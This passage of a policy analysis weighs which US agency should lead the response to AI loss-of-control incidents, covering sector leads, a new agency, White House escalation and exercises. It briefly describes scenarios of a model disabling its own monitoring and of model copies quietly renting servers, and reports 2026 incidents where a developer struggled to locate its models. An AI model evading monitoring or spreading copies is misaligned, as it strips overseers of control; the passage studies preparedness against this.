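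A group run by the National Security Council would be more durable. It could bring together every department and put decisions before the president, which the most drastic containment measures would require. The argument against it is that senior officials can't manage technical details for days on end. The players in RAND's exercise sat on such a committee and still lacked a list of what to switch off. The White House would work better settling disputes brought by a lead agency than leading the response itself.

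#### A new agency

Congress could give a new agency powers that the other candidates lack, such as inspecting developers, demanding a report within 24 hours and ordering a temporary shutdown. The agency could act without first having to treat the event as a crime, a cyberattack or a faulty product. This option is the strongest on paper but also the slowest. The agency would compete with AI companies for staff, and for its first year or two it might add another organisation to an already crowded response. The emergency unit that Wasil and colleagues propose could be a useful compromise if the government placed it inside an existing agency, although it would still need new legal powers.

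### One fixed lead or a lead for each kind of damage?

The main disagreement is over whether to name one lead agency for all loss-of-control incidents in advance or to choose the lead according to what an incident damages. Under the second approach, the Energy Department would lead if an AI agent attacked the power grid, the Treasury if it disrupted banks, and the Federal Aviation Administration if it endangered aircraft. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would advise the lead agency about the AI model involved.

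Choosing the lead agency by the type of damage puts experienced people in charge, and they may have strong powers over their own sector. Ortega notes that on 11 September 2001 the FAA closed US airspace within an hour of the first plane hitting the World Trade Center. It didn't have to wait for investigators to identify the hijackers. An agency responsible for AI would not have known how to land thousands of aircraft safely.

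This approach works badly when there is no obvious damage yet. In the in-house case, a model disables its monitoring but no sector is harmed. In the copies case, the copies may quietly rent servers for weeks. Early action could prevent the most harm in these situations, but no sector agency would have a reason to take charge.

Sector agencies may also want opposite responses. Suppose an agent is freezing bank payments, while thousands of hospitals use the same model to manage appointments. The Treasury wants the developer to switch off the model at once, but the health department wants it to keep running until the hospitals have a backup. CAISI could explain the technical options, but it only advises and couldn't overrule either department. The dispute would go to the White House, and the agent would keep freezing payments in the meantime.

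A fixed lead agency would give the developer one number to call and could rehearse with the companies. It would also see reports from different sectors, and might notice that one model was behind all of them. The best objection is that officials would first have to recognise an AI incident. If they were unsure, they might wait for the AI lead to act while the lead waited for proof that the case was its responsibility. A broad definition of an AI incident would also send the lead more ordinary failures than it could handle.

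The disagreement is largely about which part of the response is harder. If developers can stop their models quickly, most of the remaining work is repairing damage, and sector agencies should lead it. If stopping the models is harder, that work needs its own permanent lead. The 2026 incidents point towards the second view, since OpenAI had difficulty finding all of its own models even while cooperating.

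The two approaches can also be combined. One agency could always lead on stopping the model, while sector agencies dealt with the effects. That agency could start work on a reasonable suspicion of loss of control and hand the case back if a person turned out to be responsible. Starting too early would do little harm, because isolating an affected data centre makes sense whether or not a person is responsible.

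The combined approach would still need a rule for involving the White House, and the severity scale from the Institute for Security and Technology provides one. Verma explains in the institute's *Q&A* (2026) that people can still reverse the problem at level 3 but may be losing that ability at level 4. The lead agency could call in the president's advisers when it was no longer confident of regaining control, rather than when the damage reached a certain size.

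### Would the existing crisis system be enough?

A sceptic could argue that the government doesn't need a special lead or plan for AI. It already has a system for coordinating agencies in any emergency, and the measures that RAND's players would have taken regardless of the attacker are mostly ordinary cyber defence. Agencies are also practising. In October the acting federal chief information security officer, Michael Duffy, said his council was preparing its second governmentwide incident-response exercise, according to MeriTalk's *Federal CISO*.

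Specialised plans can also fail. Mengesha and colleagues point out that pandemic influenza topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the resulting preparations didn't anticipate how people without symptoms would spread COVID-19. In the United States, 12 of the 15 scenarios used to develop a national list of emergency capabilities involved terrorism. An AI plan written around the Hugging Face break-in could be just as narrow.

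These are good arguments against a detailed script, but weaker ones against choosing a lead. A named office with a duty officer would be useful even in scenarios nobody had predicted. Mengesha and colleagues' ratings also suggest that existing institutions could partly absorb biological and cyber crises, but not a loss of control. Their pilot is too small to settle the question, but RAND's players independently reached a similar view, even though some of them had run large parts of the existing system. They wanted a detailed plan before the crisis.

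The sceptics are probably right about consequence management, but their case is weakest on containment, where the government would have to find the right developer, understand its model and get it switched off.

An exercise could measure how long it takes for one agency to accept the lead, reach the affected companies and find someone with the legal power to order a shutdown. It might begin on a Saturday night, with a developer reporting that it can't confirm it has stopped an AI agent. No published exercise appears to have tried this.
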